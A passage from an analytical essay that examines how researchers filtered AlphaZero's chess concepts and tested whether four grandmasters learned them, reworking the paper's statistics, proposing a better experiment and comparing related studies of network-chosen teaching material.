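This is puzzling, because finding a suitable student for a concept is no reason to reject it. A typical middlegame position has 30 or more legal moves, so a network choosing at random would agree with AlphaZero about 3% of the time. If the researchers could go back as far as they liked in AlphaZero's training, they should find a checkpoint with an agreement rate below 0.2 for almost every concept.

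The figure makes more sense if the researchers used one fixed student, such as the checkpoint from 16,000 iterations. They could then have dropped every concept on which this student already agreed with AlphaZero at least 20% of the time. On this reading, they rejected concepts without needing to teach them, so no concept was rejected because the student failed to learn it. A concept with 25% agreement would be dropped, even though the student still had three-quarters of the moves to learn.

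Alternatively, the 97.6% may cover the whole procedure, including concepts that the student was taught but didn't learn. In that case there must have been a pass mark, such as a minimum gain over the student trained on random positions. Neither the preprint nor the main text of the PNAS version states one, so another team couldn't reproduce the selection, and readers can't tell how large a gain was required to keep a concept.

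The filter's value as evidence about human learning depends on why most candidates failed. If most failed because the student couldn't learn them, the high rejection rate would be some evidence that most vectors contain nothing teachable. If most failed because an early checkpoint already found too many of the moves, the filter mainly selected positions whose solutions look wrong to a very weak player. Some of those solutions will be subtle, like the retreat to c1, and others will be ordinary tactics that the checkpoint hasn't learned yet.

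The learning curves in the PNAS version show that a student can learn certain concepts, but not that it would have failed to learn the rejected ones. The researchers could test this by teaching the same student a random sample of the rejected concepts. If it learned them just as well, the filter would have been selecting for something other than learnability.

### Filtering for novelty

A concept can pass the student test even if every grandmaster already knows it, so the researchers also need a way to remove known ideas. Schut and colleagues give several reasons for not asking chess players which ideas are new. Any new idea is likely to resemble some broader known one, such as sacrificing material for long-term compensation, but it may still be new in how it applies to a particular arrangement of pieces. A verbal description would hide this because it has to use existing words, and the method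 doesn't produce descriptions anyway.

The researchers score each concept separately by comparing its vector with AlphaZero's games and with human games. They do this because the rank comparison in layer 19 (8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games, 7,857 for human games) can't show which ideas are missing from human play.

They begin with a singular value decomposition of each set of latent representations. This produces a list of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the data each one accounts for. They take the first k directions from each list and use linear regression to find the combination that comes closest to the concept vector. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

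novelty = ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖ − ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖.

The hᵢ are the directions from human games, the aᵢ are the directions from AlphaZero's games, and βᵢ and γᵢ are the best-fitting coefficients. A positive score means that AlphaZero's directions reproduce the vector more accurately than the human ones.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the layer has three entries and the concept vector is (0.6, 0, 0.8). The first direction from human games is (1, 0, 0), and the second is (0, 1, 0). From AlphaZero's games, the first is (0, 0, 1) and the second is (1, 0, 0). With k = 1, the human direction reproduces only the 0.6, which leaves an error of 0.8. AlphaZero's direction reproduces the 0.8, which leaves an error of 0.6. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors, 0.2. With k = 2, the human error stays at 0.8, but AlphaZero's two directions reproduce the vector exactly, so the score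 rises to 0.8.

The researchers use the same k for both sets because AlphaZero's games have more directions available, and using all of them would favour those games. They repeat the calculation for different values of k and keep a concept only if its score is positive for every value. The concept in the example passes this test.

The equations in the PNAS version contain an error. The positions are the rows of a matrix Z, which is decomposed as UΣVᵀ, and the directions are taken from the columns of U. Those columns have 17,184 entries, one per position, while a concept vector in layer 19 has 16,384. The directions should be the columns of V, which have the right length. The calculation would be impossible as printed, so the error is presumably only in the notation.

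The novelty filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the student test. It is fairly lenient because any positive score is enough, so a concept passes even if human games reproduce it almost as well as AlphaZero's games do.

AlphaZero's games also have an advantage in the comparison because the researchers extracted every concept vector from positions in those games, so the vectors may fit them better whether or not the ideas are new. One way to test this is to extract vectors for well-known ideas from the same games and count how many pass. If about 73% of those also had positive scores, the filter would not be detecting novelty, but its results would be much more convincing if only a few did. A random vector should pass at any single value of k about half the time, and less often at all of them, so the concepts that reached this stage do fit AlphaZero's games better than chance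 would predict.

The student filter would keep 24 of 1,000 candidates. The novelty filter would remove 6 or 7 of these, leaving 17 or 18 for the researchers to choose from when preparing puzzles for the grandmasters.

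## What happened when grandmasters were taught the surviving concepts?

All four grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions. In total, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles at the start and 24 of the new ones at the end. They still missed more than half of the new puzzles, and they sometimes considered AlphaZero's move but chose another.

### Who took part

Schut and colleagues chose world-class players because they suspected that only people at the limit of human chess knowledge could learn something beyond it. They refer to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with help. A concept that nobody has yet is more likely to fall in that zone for a top grandmaster than for a club player.

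According to the preprint, one of the four grandmasters was rated between 2600 and 2700 and the other three between 2700 and 2800. The PNAS version puts all four in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues describe all four as current or former world champions, which is true if you count the women's title and the title in blitz (very fast chess). Gukesh won the main title in December 2024, after the experiment.

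Kramnik had co-written McGrath and colleagues' paper on AlphaZero, so at least one of the four grandmasters already knew AlphaZero's play well when he saw the first puzzle. Nobody outside the project can tell whether this helped, because the researchers don't link any score or comment to a named player.

### Five hours of puzzles

Three of the players studied three concepts each and the fourth studied four, for a total of 13 different concepts. The researchers could not tell in advance which concepts people would be able to learn, so they preferred to try as many as possible. Because only one player studied each concept, a failure could be due to the concept or to the player.

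The experiment had three phases. The players worked at home, and the times below come from the preprint.

1. For two hours, the player solved four puzzles for each concept, choosing a move and describing their thinking in their own words.
2. For one hour, the player went through the same puzzles again, this time with AlphaZero's continuations.
3. For two hours, the player solved four new puzzles for each concept, again with written comments.

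A player with three concepts therefore had ten minutes for each puzzle and five minutes for each of AlphaZero's solutions. With four concepts, these times fell to seven and a half minutes and just under four minutes. The PNAS version says that each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this counts the first set twice. Most of the players saw 24 different positions, and the one with four concepts saw about 32.

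According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, the solutions contained the main line and a few relevant variations, but no explanations. Schut and colleagues call this the simplest way to teach, and it avoids the risk that a written explanation is wrong.

The paper compares the procedure to ordinary chess coaching, in which students solve puzzles on one theme, such as sacrifices. The grandmasters' task was harder because they never saw labels for the concepts. A player with 12 puzzles from three concepts had to work out which positions belonged together, or learn what they could without knowing. The student network's task was much easier because it studied only one concept at a time.

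The researchers divided each concept's puzzles at random between the first and last phases so that neither set would be systematically harder. With only four puzzles in each set, one could still easily be harder by chance.

### Choosing the puzzles and marking the answers

The student and novelty filters select concepts, but a good concept can still have prototype positions that make bad puzzles. In some of them, another move might be almost as good as AlphaZero's, and a player who chose it would unfairly get the puzzle wrong. The preprint describes an extra round of screening for the individual puzzles.

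Under the preprint's rule, players got no credit for choosing AlphaZero's move for the wrong reasons, whereas the student network only had to match the move.

This rule reduces the effect of lucky guesses, which matters when a player has only four puzzles per concept. But it also means that someone had to judge the players' reasoning. Schut and colleagues have published all the puzzles but keep the individual answers private, so outsiders can't check the marking.

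The rule could also have raised the later scores slightly. By the final phase, the players had spent an hour with AlphaZero's continuations and knew what kind of plan it tends to follow. If they described their own plans in similar terms, they might have received credit for moves they would also have found in the first phase but explained in a way that didn't count. Estimating how often this happened would require seeing the answers.

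### The scores

| Grandmaster | First puzzles solved | New puzzles solved after the lesson | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | +6 |

The last row uses the preprint's percentages. The PNAS version lists the fourth player's final score as 7 out of 15, which would be 47% and an increase of 9 points, but it lists an increase of 6. Either the 15 is a misprint, or one puzzle was dropped and nobody updated the percentage. The PNAS version also lists 16 instead of 17 for the third player because of rounding.

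The player who started with no correct answers improved the most, and the player with the best starting score improved the least. The four players improved by 5, 3, 2 and 1 puzzles. The total of 11 puzzles over 13 concepts matches the average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept that Schut and colleagues report.

The players did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, equally well on 3 and worse on 2. Since each decline was at least one puzzle, the eight improvements must add up to at least 13 puzzles, or about 1.6 out of 4 per concept. So when a player improved on a concept, they typically solved one or two more of the four puzzles.

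The grandmasters began with a score of 25%, which is surprisingly low for players of their standard and not far above the 20% limit for the student network. However, they also had to give the right reasons, and their puzzles had gone through extra screening.

The extra screening may have removed the easiest positions, but the remaining puzzles were difficult for some of the best players in the world. This partly answers the worry that such a weak student would let through ordinary tactics. If most of the surviving concepts had been ordinary tactics, the grandmasters would have solved nearly all the puzzles at the first attempt.

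However, a puzzle may be difficult only because it requires more calculation than a person can manage in ten minutes, not because it contains a new idea. One has to look at the positions to tell which was the case.

### A queen sacrifice that depends on one pawn

Schut and colleagues discuss one concept in detail because the player's score on it rose from 0 to 2 out of 4. They illustrate it with two first-phase puzzles that the player got wrong.

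In the first puzzle, White is still bringing pieces into play on the ninth move. The grandmaster played 9.Be3, a natural move that develops the bishop and helps control the centre. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5 instead. Black can then attack the bishop by moving a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. Each side has used one extra move, so the position is the same as after 9.Be3 except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

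The value of this small difference appears a few moves later. In AlphaZero's line, Black castles, the players exchange knights in the centre, and White's queen captures a pawn on d4. Black then moves a knight to g4, opening a line for a bishop to attack the queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight with a pawn. Black's bishop captures the queen, and White's bishop recaptures.

Chess players usually value a queen at 9 points and a knight or bishop at 3. White has given up the queen for a knight, a bishop and the pawn captured earlier, or 9 points for 7. White gets no quick checkmate in return and continues developing pieces. White is better because Black's pawn on h6 leaves the black king vulnerable, but would be losing if the pawn were on h7. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* compares the two positions and reaches much the same conclusion.

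The Lichess post also gives a more ordinary reason for the bishop's detour. After 9.Be3, Black can exchange a knight on f3, move the other knight to h5 and advance a pawn to f5, with a good position. That advance is weaker if Black already has a pawn on h6. A grandmaster could therefore prefer 9.Bg5 without seeing the queen sacrifice. Whether this counted as the right reason under the strict marking rule would be a matter of judgement.

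The second puzzle comes from later in a game. White's king is on b1, and AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2. Five moves later in AlphaZero's line, White pushes the pawn in front of the king from b2 to b4 and lets Black's queen take it with check. Players learn early to leave the pawns in front of their king where they are, but here the advance opens the position when Black is badly placed for it. White's king moves into the corner, a rook moves from h3 to a3, and White comes out ahead despite also sacrificing a knight.

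After seeing this analysis, the grandmaster explained the queen move well. It stops a black knight from coming to e4, protects the pawn on f4, and puts the queen on a better square in case White later plays b4. The grandmaster called the b4 plan "not natural".

Schut and colleagues say the puzzles share the use of tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic and preventive goals, often while improving the placement of White's pieces. In both, White makes a quiet move that prepares an unusual sacrifice. They wrote these descriptions themselves and warn that such summaries may not capture the whole concept. They also acknowledge that it may be unclear exactly what the examples share, or why AlphaZero would treat them as one idea.

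The description is very broad. Strong players often make quiet moves that prepare a sacrifice, and a student who knew only this summary would have little idea when to play 9.Bg5 or 21.Qd2. The player may have learned something more precise from the positions. But since the individual answers are private, nobody can check whether the solutions to the two puzzles the player later solved resemble these two examples.

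### Space or material

The preprint also discusses a concept that a player did not learn, in which AlphaZero prefers space to material. A player has more space when their pawns are further up the board, which gives their own pieces more room to move and the opponent's pieces less. Material is the total value of a player's pieces. Anyone can see that they are a pawn down, but it takes experience to judge whether extra space makes up for it, and the benefit may not appear for 20 moves.

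In one puzzle, AlphaZero advances a pawn to g4 on move 33, and the grandmaster found this move. In another, AlphaZero advances a pawn to a4 on move 18, but the grandmaster rejected that move.

The player was willing to choose space over material in one position but not in another, which suggests that the idea was not completely foreign to them. The move a4 was also familiar in style, since players already knew that AlphaZero often pushes its edge pawns. More likely, the player disagreed with AlphaZero's evaluation of the space in that position, and a few lines of analysis were not enough to change their mind.

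Showing players how AlphaZero would continue after its own move is a poor way to settle this kind of disagreement, because a player who prefers another move needs to know what is wrong with that one. Schut and colleagues suggest that future studies could let players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies. They also think players might gain deeper insights with unlimited time.

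### What the players called new

The grandmasters were generally appreciative. In the comments that Schut and colleagues quote, they describe ideas as "clever", "very interesting" and "very nice", and one mentions "something new". But one player found a position "very complicated" and said it was not easy to understand what to do. In another comment, a player called a plan "hard to spot" even after seeing AlphaZero's solution.

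The grandmasters' comments are useful because few people are better placed to recognise an unfamiliar plan. But a move can be hard to spot without being new, and most of the praise would suit any good puzzle. The comments that call a move unnatural are more informative, because they point to a conflict with the advice players normally follow. For example, the b4 advance exposes the king and gives up a pawn.

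The players commented on particular moves and positions. They never saw the concept labels, so they couldn't say that a concept was new. A player might find the queen sacrifice in one puzzle original and the king move in another surprising without connecting the two.

According to Schut and colleagues, ideas such as provoking a weakness are familiar, and only the way AlphaZero combines and applies them is new. If they are right, the players mostly had to learn when to set aside a rule that they already knew had exceptions.

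### Seeing the move and not playing it

The preprint reports that players sometimes named AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one, as happened with the pawn advance. The scoring counts such an answer as wrong, just as if the player had never thought of the move.

These two kinds of miss call for different lessons. A player who never considers retreating the queen to c1 needs to learn that such a move is possible, while one who considers it but prefers to capture on h5 needs to judge it better. Many of the improvements could have come from this second group. After an hour of watching AlphaZero's odd-looking moves succeed, a player might have become more willing to trust a move they would previously have considered and rejected. Schut and colleagues accept that the lesson may have primed players to look for counterintuitive moves in general, although they argue that grandmasters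 already do this routinely.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a Lichess post about the preprint, expresses doubt that the players learned many new concepts. It argues that people often know a concept and notice it in a position but don't play the move because they miss something important in the variations. It adds that weighing several ideas against each other is often harder than finding them. On this view, the grandmasters missed AlphaZero's moves mainly because they calculate less well than AlphaZero.

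The queen sacrifice fits this explanation. Any grandmaster knows that a bishop can provoke a pawn move and then retreat. To find the deeper reason for 9.Bg5, the player has to calculate past the point where White seems to lose the queen, judge correctly that White is better, and notice that the same sacrifice fails with the pawn on h7. Knowing the general idea won't help a player who misjudges the final position.

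An hour with AlphaZero's solutions can't have made anyone much better at calculating, yet the players solved more of the new puzzles. If the improvement is real, and not due to easier puzzles or more generous marking, they must have learned something they could use in other positions. It could be as modest as a habit of calculating one move further after a sacrifice that looks bad, which would be useful but might apply equally well to all 13 concepts. The players' comments could help show whether they learned new ideas or got better at judging moves they already considered. If the extra correct answers were mostly moves that players had previously mentioned and rejected, the lesson changed their judgement. If they had never mentioned similar moves before, they more likely learned a new idea. The published results combine these two cases.

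## Does the grandmaster study show that the filter predicts human learning?

The grandmasters' scores bear on two claims. The first is that people can learn some of the concepts that survive the filters, and the second is that passing the student test makes a concept more likely to be one that people can learn. The scores could support the first claim without supporting the second. Similarly, if a coach hand-picks a few pupils and they all improve, the coach can evidently teach, but we can't tell whether the coach can spot talent without knowing how the rejected pupils would have done.

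### How strong is the evidence that the players improved?

All four players solved more puzzles after the lesson. If the lesson did nothing and each player was equally likely to get better or worse, the chance of all four getting better would be (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or about 6%. This calculation is called a sign test because it uses only the direction of each change. With four players, the lowest probability it can give is 1/16, so the result would miss the customary 5% threshold even when every player improves. The fourth player also improved by only one puzzle, so with one different answer, only three players would have improved.

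The size of the improvement is more informative. The players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 52, if the fourth player's final set had 16 puzzles. If all 104 answers were independent, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 2% of the time. (Neither version of the paper contains these calculations, which use only the published scores.)

But answers from one player are not independent. A player who is tired in the first session may miss several puzzles as a result, and one who learns a useful habit from the lesson may solve several more in the last session. If each player's answers within a session were perfectly correlated, the 104 answers would provide only four comparisons, one per player. Treating each player's change as one observation gives an average gain of 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1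 to 46.

Schut and colleagues use concepts as the unit instead. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The standard error, which measures how much such an average would typically vary by chance, is too small for the results they describe. Players improved on 8 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. The smallest standard error consistent with those results is 0.32, which comes from five gains of 2 puzzles, three gains of 1, three concepts with no change and two losses of 1.

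The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, not 7. That would still be significant on an ordinary test (p of about 0.02), but only if the three or four concepts each player studied in the same sessions can be treated as independent.

Much of the gain also comes from one player, who went from 0 to 5 out of 12. The other three together went from 13 to 19 out of 40. Chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about one time in six.

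A player who misses all 12 puzzles was probably unlucky, and would tend to do better on a second set even without a lesson. This effect, called regression to the mean, could explain why the player with the lowest starting score improved most and the one with the highest improved least. It can't easily explain the average gain, because nobody chose these players for their low first scores, and those who were lucky at first should have tended to score lower the second time.

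Regression to the mean matters more for the concept that Schut and colleagues discuss in detail, on which the player's score rose from 0 to 2 out of 4. If a player always had a one-in-three chance of solving a puzzle, the score would rise from 0 to 2 or more on about 8% of concepts. With 13 concepts, you would expect about one such result by chance alone.

### What else could have raised the scores?

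The final set of puzzles may have been easier. Suppose a player can solve three of a concept's eight puzzles without any lesson. A random division into two sets of four can't split those three evenly, so the player will seem to improve half the time and to get worse the other half. One time in 14, all three will be in the final set and the player will go from 0 to 3. If all 13 concepts were like this, the total gain would reach 11 puzzles about 3% of the time. Unequal difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, though it could easily explain part of it.

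The random division doesn't control for anything that changed between the first session and the last. By the last session, the players were used to the format, and the lesson may have primed them to look for counterintuitive moves. This would have raised their scores on every concept, even if they had understood none of them. Always looking for such moves would be a bad habit in a real game, where the obvious move is often right and players aren't told when a position is a puzzle.

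The student test controlled for this by training a second copy of the network on random positions. The grandmaster study had no control group. Such a group could have solved the same first puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions for an hour, and then solved the same final puzzles. If that group had also gained 11 puzzles, the improvement would not have depended on the particular concepts. If it had gained only 3, the other 8 would have been reasonable evidence of concept learning.

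With less effort, the study could also have had each player solve a few puzzles from a concept that another player was studying, before and after their own lesson, without showing them the solutions. Improvement on those puzzles would have measured the general effect, but the study would have tried fewer concepts.

Some factors could have hidden real learning. Schut and colleagues say that overthinking and differences in puzzle difficulty may have affected the scores. A player who has just watched several queen sacrifices succeed may look for a complicated idea in a position that needs a simple move. This could partly explain why scores on two concepts fell after the lesson. Without a control group, we cannot estimate whether such losses were larger or smaller than the gains from general familiarity.

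The players probably improved, but the cause is much less certain. That people can learn some of these concepts is only one of several explanations that fit the scores.

### Why the study can't test the filter

To find out whether the student test predicts human learning, researchers need to know whether people can learn the concepts that fail it. In the table below, a concept counts as learned if the player solved more of its puzzles after the lesson than before.

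| | People learned it | People did not learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Student test passed | 8 | 5 |
| Student test failed | Unknown | Unknown |

The success rate in the top row is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 32% to 86%. This rate probably overstates how many concepts the players learned. If a player had a constant 35% chance of solving each puzzle, their score would rise on about 36% of concepts by luck, or between 4 and 5 of the 13.

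Even a precise success rate for the concepts that passed the filter (the top row) would not show whether the filter works, because we would also need the rate for the concepts it rejected. Suppose 24 of 1,000 candidate concepts pass the student test and people can learn 62% of them, or about 15. If people could also learn 62% of the 976 rejected concepts, the filter would have rejected about 600 concepts that people could learn, and choosing 24 at random would have worked just as well.

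If people could learn only 5% of the rejected concepts, the filter would be very useful, since it would raise the success rate from about 6% to 62%. But it would still discard 49 of the 64 learnable concepts, or about three-quarters. That loss hardly matters if the researchers only want a few good concepts for a few grandmasters, but it matters a great deal if they want to know what people could learn from AlphaZero.

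Rejected concepts may well have a low success rate, because many vectors probably fit one position by accident, and puzzles chosen with such a vector may have nothing useful in common. But if the grandmasters improved mainly by getting used to AlphaZero's style, they would have improved on those puzzles too. Teaching a few rejected concepts would therefore have filled in the bottom row and shown how much players gain from puzzles that don't share a teachable idea.

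A weaker test would be to check whether, among the 13 concepts that passed, the grandmasters improved more on those that produced larger gains in the student. Schut and colleagues don't report this comparison in the main text of the PNAS version. With only 13 concepts, the test could easily miss a real relationship. It would detect a correlation of 0.4 between student and human gains (on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one) only about 27% of the time. All 13 concepts had also passed the same filter, so their student gains may have been too similar to reveal much.

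Schut and colleagues call their human study a proof of concept and write that "a larger scale study is important to draw statistical conclusions". In the preprint, they also warn that teaching people may differ from teaching a network. They tried many concepts because they couldn't tell which ones people would learn, so they evidently didn't think that passing the student test guaranteed that people could learn a concept.

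The paper calls any concept that a network has learned "teachable", so readers can easily take the result to show more than it does. The link between what a network can learn and what people can learn is an assumption, and the grandmaster study has no comparison that could have proved it wrong.

### Replications and related work

No replication of the grandmaster study appears to have been published as of October 2026. The closest follow-up is *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, but it doesn't repeat the human experiment. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* argues that the grandmasters mainly lacked calculating ability. This is an objection to the claim about human learning, not to the filter.

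The chess work is also the last study in Schut's (2025) doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*. The thesis sets out a four-stage procedure: decide what a good explanation needs, locate the knowledge in the model, verify that it influences the model's behaviour, and translate it into a form people can understand. The procedure has no separate stage for checking whether the selected concepts are easier for people than the rejected ones.

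Outsiders can't rerun the whole project without AlphaZero, but other strong players could solve both sets of published puzzles without a lesson, which would show whether the final puzzles were easier. A second group could study the solutions between the two sets. This would be a good test of whether people can learn the concepts that passed the filter. It wouldn't test the filter itself, because the published puzzles all come from those concepts.

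Another recent chess study did compare an automatic score with human judgement for both high and low scores. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, had language models explain why the engine Stockfish prefers one move to another. The explanations use motifs, which are features that a position either has or lacks, such as a dangerous passed pawn. A motif gets a high score if it distinguishes good positions from bad ones among positions the model hasn't seen.

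Some of the bad positions are near-misses, which come from lines that begin well but lose the advantage later. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the good positions from the ordinary bad ones but is also true of a near-miss, so it scores low. The student test has no comparable check for superficial similarities between positions.

Fifteen titled players then chose between pairs of explanations without seeing the scores. They preferred the higher-scoring one in 60.8% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval, 49.8% to 71.5%, barely includes the 50% expected from random choice. On questions where at least 75% of the players agreed, they preferred the higher-scoring explanation 63.7% of the time when the scores differed by at least 0.25, and 76.9% of the time when they differed by at least 0.75.

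This is some evidence that an automatic score can track what strong players find convincing. However, each pair contained one explanation from Press and Golubev's new method and one from prompting the same model. Players preferred the new method's explanation 59.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as they preferred the higher-scoring explanation. They may have been responding to some other difference between the methods, such as how the explanations were worded. Players only said which explanation was better, and nobody tested whether reading it improved their play.

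### A better experiment

A proper test of the filter would teach people some concepts that passed it and some that failed. Only about 1 in 40 candidates passes, so a random sample would contain almost none that passed, and the researchers would have to sample the two sets separately. Both sets of concepts should then go through the same novelty test, puzzle screening and lessons. Otherwise, better results for the concepts that passed could be due to better puzzles.

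The rejected group should include concepts that the student failed to learn, as well as any that the researchers dropped because the student already found too many of AlphaZero's moves. Puzzles chosen with random vectors would also be useful. If people gained as much from rejected concepts as from passed ones, but less from random vectors, the filter would be discarding real ideas. If only the passed concepts beat random vectors, the filter would be removing noise as intended.

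Researchers should counterbalance each concept's puzzles by making two sets, A and B, and having half the players start with A and finish with B while the other half do the reverse. Suppose B is easier by 20 percentage points and the lesson adds 10. Players who finish with B will seem to gain 30 points, and players who finish with A will seem to lose 10. The average gain is 10 points, which is the true effect of the lesson.

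A random-puzzle group would solve the same puzzles before and after but study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions in between. The concept-specific gain would be the difference in improvement between the two groups, as in the student test. The people marking the answers shouldn't know which group a player was in or whether an answer came before or after the lesson. Researchers should report scores with and without the requirement to give the right reason, because the student network only has to find the move.

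The main result would be the correlation between the student's gain on each concept and the human gain. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a relationship of a given size if it exists. For a correlation of 0.4 and the usual 5% threshold, the number of concepts required is

n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.424)² ≈ 47.

Here, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, 0.84 from the 80% power, and 0.424 is the correlation after a standard transformation, ½ ln(1.4/0.6).

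This figure applies to the correlation between the measured gains, and four puzzles before a lesson and four after it measure one player's gain very poorly. If the chance of solving a puzzle is about 35%, luck alone gives the measured gain a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. If the true gains have a standard deviation of 15 points across concepts, a true correlation of 0.4 would shrink to about 0.16 in the data with one player per concept, as in the grandmaster study. Detecting it would take almost 300 concepts. With ten players per concept, about 72 concepts would be enough.

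In the original study, a player who was taught three concepts spent roughly 100 minutes on each. At that rate, teaching 72 concepts to ten players each would take about 1,200 hours, compared with 20 hours for the four grandmasters, and adding an equally large group that studies random puzzles would double the total. Few grandmasters would be available, so most participants would have to be weaker players. They would be easier to recruit, and the researchers could use concepts that grandmasters already know. But Schut and colleagues suspect that players below the top level may need a different kind of teaching from a set of solved puzzles, so a failure to learn from these lessons might not mean that the concept was too hard.

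## What have other studies found when both networks and people were taught?

Several studies outside chess come closer than the grandmaster study to testing whether a network's results predict people's results. In each, researchers used a network to choose, score or improve material and then gave it to people. Some also gave people material that had done badly with the network, which Schut and colleagues did not do.

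### Choosing examples for a fixed student

In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) trained one network to teach another. The teacher network receives a concept, such as a particular rectangle, and gives the student network a few examples, such as points inside the rectangle. The student guesses the concept, and the loss measures how far the guess is from the actual concept.

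Researchers usually train such a pair jointly, adjusting both networks to reduce the same loss. The student learns the concepts, but the teacher's examples often mean nothing to a person. The teacher could, for instance, use a picture of a giraffe to mean "dog". In the rectangle task, four numbers describe a rectangle (the lowest and highest values of each coordinate), and two points also have four coordinates between them. The teacher can therefore encode the four numbers as two points in any reversible way, as long as the student learns to decode them. Every such code gives the same loss, so joint training doesn't favour points inside the rectangle.

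The remedy is to train the student first, on random examples, and then keep it fixed while the teacher learns. A student trained only on random points inside rectangles learns to guess a rectangle that contains the points. The teacher can't change how this student responds to examples, so it has to find the two points that lead to the right guess, which are opposite corners. Human teachers tend to choose opposite corners too. The student has to stay fixed, because when the researchers trained it on random examples but then let it change alongside the teacher, the teacher's examples were no easier to interpret than with joint training from the start.

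In another task, the teacher taught concepts made up of one or more properties, such as "red" or "red circle", using shapes that varied in type, size, colour and border. A good pair of examples shares only the concept's properties. For "red", the teacher chose a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one. It chose such pairs 87% of the time, compared with 36% for random examples and 0% for a jointly trained teacher.

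The researchers then tried this task on 80 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. For each of ten concepts, half the people saw two random examples and the other half saw two that the teacher network had chosen. Everyone then classified four new images, two of which fitted the concept. The group with the teacher's examples got 76% right and the group with random examples got 71%. Guessing would give 50%. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to only two more correct answers out of 40.

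A second test, with sixty people, used concepts with two typical values, such as lines that are usually either 4 or 16 units long. A concept counted as learned only if the person rated all five test lines correctly, which would happen about 3% of the time by random guessing. People who saw the teacher's examples learned 18% of the concepts, and people who saw random examples learned 8%. One person who saw the teacher's examples learned seven of the ten concepts, while nobody who saw random examples learned more than two.

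People learned less well than the student network in both tasks. Milli and colleagues attribute this partly to different prior expectations. Many people seemed to assume there was only one typical length, so they accepted lines halfway between the two examples. In the other task, they paid too much attention to colour.

No human group saw the jointly trained teacher's examples, so the study did not directly test whether private codes fail with people. In the chess project, such a code could hardly have developed during training, because each lesson started from a saved checkpoint and the researchers didn't adjust AlphaZero to suit the student. Keeping only the few concepts that pass the student test also fits the material to the student, but much more mildly.

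*L-WISE* (2024) also used a network to choose examples for people, who were learning categories of images. The network predicted how hard each image would be to recognise, and the lessons moved from easier images to harder ones. The researchers also altered the early images to make the category more obvious. People taught this way scored significantly higher on ordinary test images and finished training sooner. But the lessons combined selection with alteration, so we can't tell from the overall gain how much the predictions of difficulty contributed.

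### Explanations that help a student model

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, used student networks to score explanations. The teacher was a version of the language model BERT that labeled film reviews as positive or negative. An explanation highlighted the 10% of words in a review that supposedly mattered most for the label. The student learned from reviews, labels and highlights, then predicted the teacher's labels for new reviews without highlights. The score was the share of predictions that matched the teacher's labels, the same measure as top-1 agreement in the chess work.

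Removing the highlights for the test prevents a method from scoring well by using them to encode the label. For example, a method could always highlight the first words of a positive review and the next few words of a negative one. A student that still saw the highlights would get every label right without learning anything about the teacher. In this experiment, such highlights lowered one student's score from 91.5% to 82.8% after 1,000 training reviews.

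Highlights based on attention, the weights that BERT gives to different words, raised the same student's score to 93.9%. Highlights from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the teacher's behaviour around one review, left the score almost unchanged at 91.3%. Random highlights gave 90.6%.

The researchers then tested three of these methods on 30 crowdworkers, in three groups. Each person studied 40 reviews with highlights and guessed the model's labels for 20 reviews without highlights. The model was wrong on half the reviews, so a person who judged every review correctly would have matched the model only half the time. The average scores were 69% with attention, 68% with LIME and 75% with random highlights, and none of the differences were significant.

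The study was too small to tell whether the network's ranking holds for people. The student network did about 3 percentage points better with attention highlights than with random ones. The study would have needed about 180 people in each group, instead of 10, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, even if all their answers were independent. The people also saw far fewer examples than the student network.

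The ranking even varied from one student network to another. Pruthi and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Tau averaged 0.52 across different students and training methods, so about three-quarters of the pairs of explanation methods came out in the same order. Attention was always at or near the top, but the order of the others depended on the student. Changing the student can reverse about a quarter of these comparisons, so a single student is a doubtful guide to how people will learn.

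Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, trained the explanations to be good teaching material. With 500 training reviews, a student matched the teacher 81.7% of the time without explanations and 91.5% of the time with the trained explanations.

The explanation method and the student changed together during this training, as in the setup that led to private codes in Milli and colleagues' work. Here the method had much less scope to develop such a code, because it could only choose how much weight to give each of the teacher's 48 attention heads (components that each weight the words differently). In an earlier attempt at training explanations, the method sometimes ended up highlighting punctuation to signal the label.

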